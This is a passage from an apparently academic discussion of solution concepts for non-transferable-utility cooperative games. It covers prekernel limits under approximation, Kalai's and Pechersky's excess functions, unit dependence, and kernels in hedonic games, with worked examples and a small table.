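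The highest equal payoff is 1, which player 2 can secure alone or with player 1. If player 2 leaves first, player 1 can still get 2 by cooperating with him. If they leave together, each gets 1. The procedure therefore allows both (2, 1) and (1, 1). Dietzenbacher and Yanovskaya prove that in non-leveled games the procedure leads to a single payoff vector whenever one of the payoff vectors it allows is in the core.

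For the NTU prekernel, the limit in game H depends on how we approximate H. We tilt the top side of the box slightly, so that player 2 can gain a little when player 1 gives up a lot, and find the balanced division for each small ε.

| Most player 2 can get if player 1 gets 0 | Most player 2 can get if player 1 gets 2 | Balanced division | Limit as ε shrinks to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + ε | 1 − ε | (½, 1 + ε/2) | (½, 1) |
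| 1 + ε | 1 | (1, 1 + ε/2) | (1, 1) |
| 1 + 2ε | 1 + ε | (2, 1 + ε) | (2, 1) |

In the second row, for instance, the top side is x2 = 1 + ε − εx1/2, so the exchange rate is ε/2. The balance condition is (ε/2)x1 = x2 − 1, which gives x1 = 1. As ε goes to 0, player 2's gain over his outside option and the exchange rate both shrink to 0, and player 1's payoff depends on their ratio, which game H does not determine.

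Other tilts lead to any x1 above 0 and up to 2. A continuity axiom like Bhattacharya's would therefore force the solution to contain (x1, 1) for every x1 from 0 to 2, which is the whole core of game H. Also requiring the slopes to converge would not prevent this, because all these slopes converge to that of the flat side.

The result is more definite if both players can gain. In the box with its corner at (1, 1) and outside options of 0, every approximation by convex sets leads to (1, 1), because Nash's solution changes continuously with a convex feasible set. If the approximating sets need not be convex, their boundary can have a tiny step near (½, 1) with a slope of −2. Player 1 then gives up 1 for every 2 that player 2 gains, and at that rate a gain of ½ for player 1 balances a gain of 1 for player 2. As the step shrinks, the balanced division approaches (½, 1). So an axiom of this kind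 must restrict the approximating games, and each restriction must be justified separately.

### Measuring gains without exchange rates

Kalai's excess functions do not need a sloping boundary. Greco, Malizia and colleagues (2014), in *Non-Transferable Utility Coalitional Games via Mixed-Integer Linear Constraints*, summarise his four conditions. The excess of a coalition

- depends only on its own members' payoffs, for a given game;
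- rises if every member gets less;
- is 0 on the boundary of what the coalition can reach;
- changes continuously with the payoffs and the game.

In Kalai's main example, the excess of a coalition S at payoffs x is the largest total that S could add to its members' payoffs in equal shares. In a TU game, this equals v(S) − x(S). The kernel then consists of the imputations at which no transfer between two players improves the ordered list of excesses.

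In game H this leaves only (2, 1). At (1, 1), player 1's payoff can rise to 2 while player 2 keeps 1. The excesses of player 2 and of the pair stay at 0, and player 1's falls from −1 to −2, so the list improves. Greco and colleagues' definition counts this as a transfer even though player 2 gives up nothing.

The drawback is dependence on units, as Moldovanu's example showed. Any excess that depends only on a coalition's own options and payoffs and equals v(S) − x(S) in TU games has this problem. Recording one player's payoff in half-units doubles the excess of his one-player coalition but not the other player's, so excesses that were equal become unequal. To correct for this, the excess would have to depend on V(N), which brings back the exchange rate.

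Pechersky, in *Proportionality in NTU Games*, avoids the problem with units by changing what the excess measures. His excess is the largest factor by which a coalition could multiply its members' payoffs, or v(S)/x(S) in a TU game. He proves that it is the only excess that satisfies five axioms:

- continuity;
- independence of units;
- agreement with v(S)/x(S) in TU games;
- if a coalition can reach only what it could reach in both of two games, its excess is the smaller of the two;
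- if it can reach everything it could reach in either game, its excess is the larger.

The theorem covers some level sets, including boxes with positive corners. In his proof, Pechersky approximates an arbitrary feasible set by a finite union of boxes.

He applies this excess to the nucleolus and prenucleolus but not to the kernel. A kernel defined with it would differ from the ordinary kernel even in TU games. Suppose two players earn 1 and 2 alone and 6 together. Equalising ratios gives (2, 4), whereas the ordinary kernel equalises differences and gives (2.5, 3.5). The ratio also changes if a player brings a fixed income to every coalition, so this approach gives up part of covariance. Iñarra and colleagues describe the existing extensions of the nucleolus to NTU games in general as "somewhat problematic".

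### Players who have nothing to trade

Under the kernel, a player already need not transfer payoff to another if he gets only what he could earn alone. We could extend this exemption to a player who cannot transfer any payoff to the other, whatever their surpluses. Every pair in a hedonic game would then be in balance, because no player in such a game can transfer payoff.

Suppose that three people get 1 each if they all stay together and 5 each in any group of two. Under the extended rule, (1, 1, 1) is in the kernel, although every pair would like to leave. It would still be in the kernel if each pair could get only 0. The core, unlike this kernel, depends on what the pairs can get. In game B, which also has an empty core, the worths of the pairs affect who gets more in the kernel. In a hedonic game there is nothing to divide, and the question is who joins whom.

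A characterisation on hedonic games alone would be easy but uninformative. Requiring that no payoff be wasted leaves only the vector of fixed payoffs, so we need no axiom about threats.

The difficult cases lie between hedonic and smooth games. For example, colleagues may be able to trade tasks and favours until one of them reaches a pay ceiling and cannot gain any more. Below the ceiling, exchange rates exist and the balance condition applies. At the ceiling, the extended excuse allows any division from which the weaker player cannot pass anything on. Kalai's excess depends on the units there, and the limiting approach can depend on how we smooth the ceiling.
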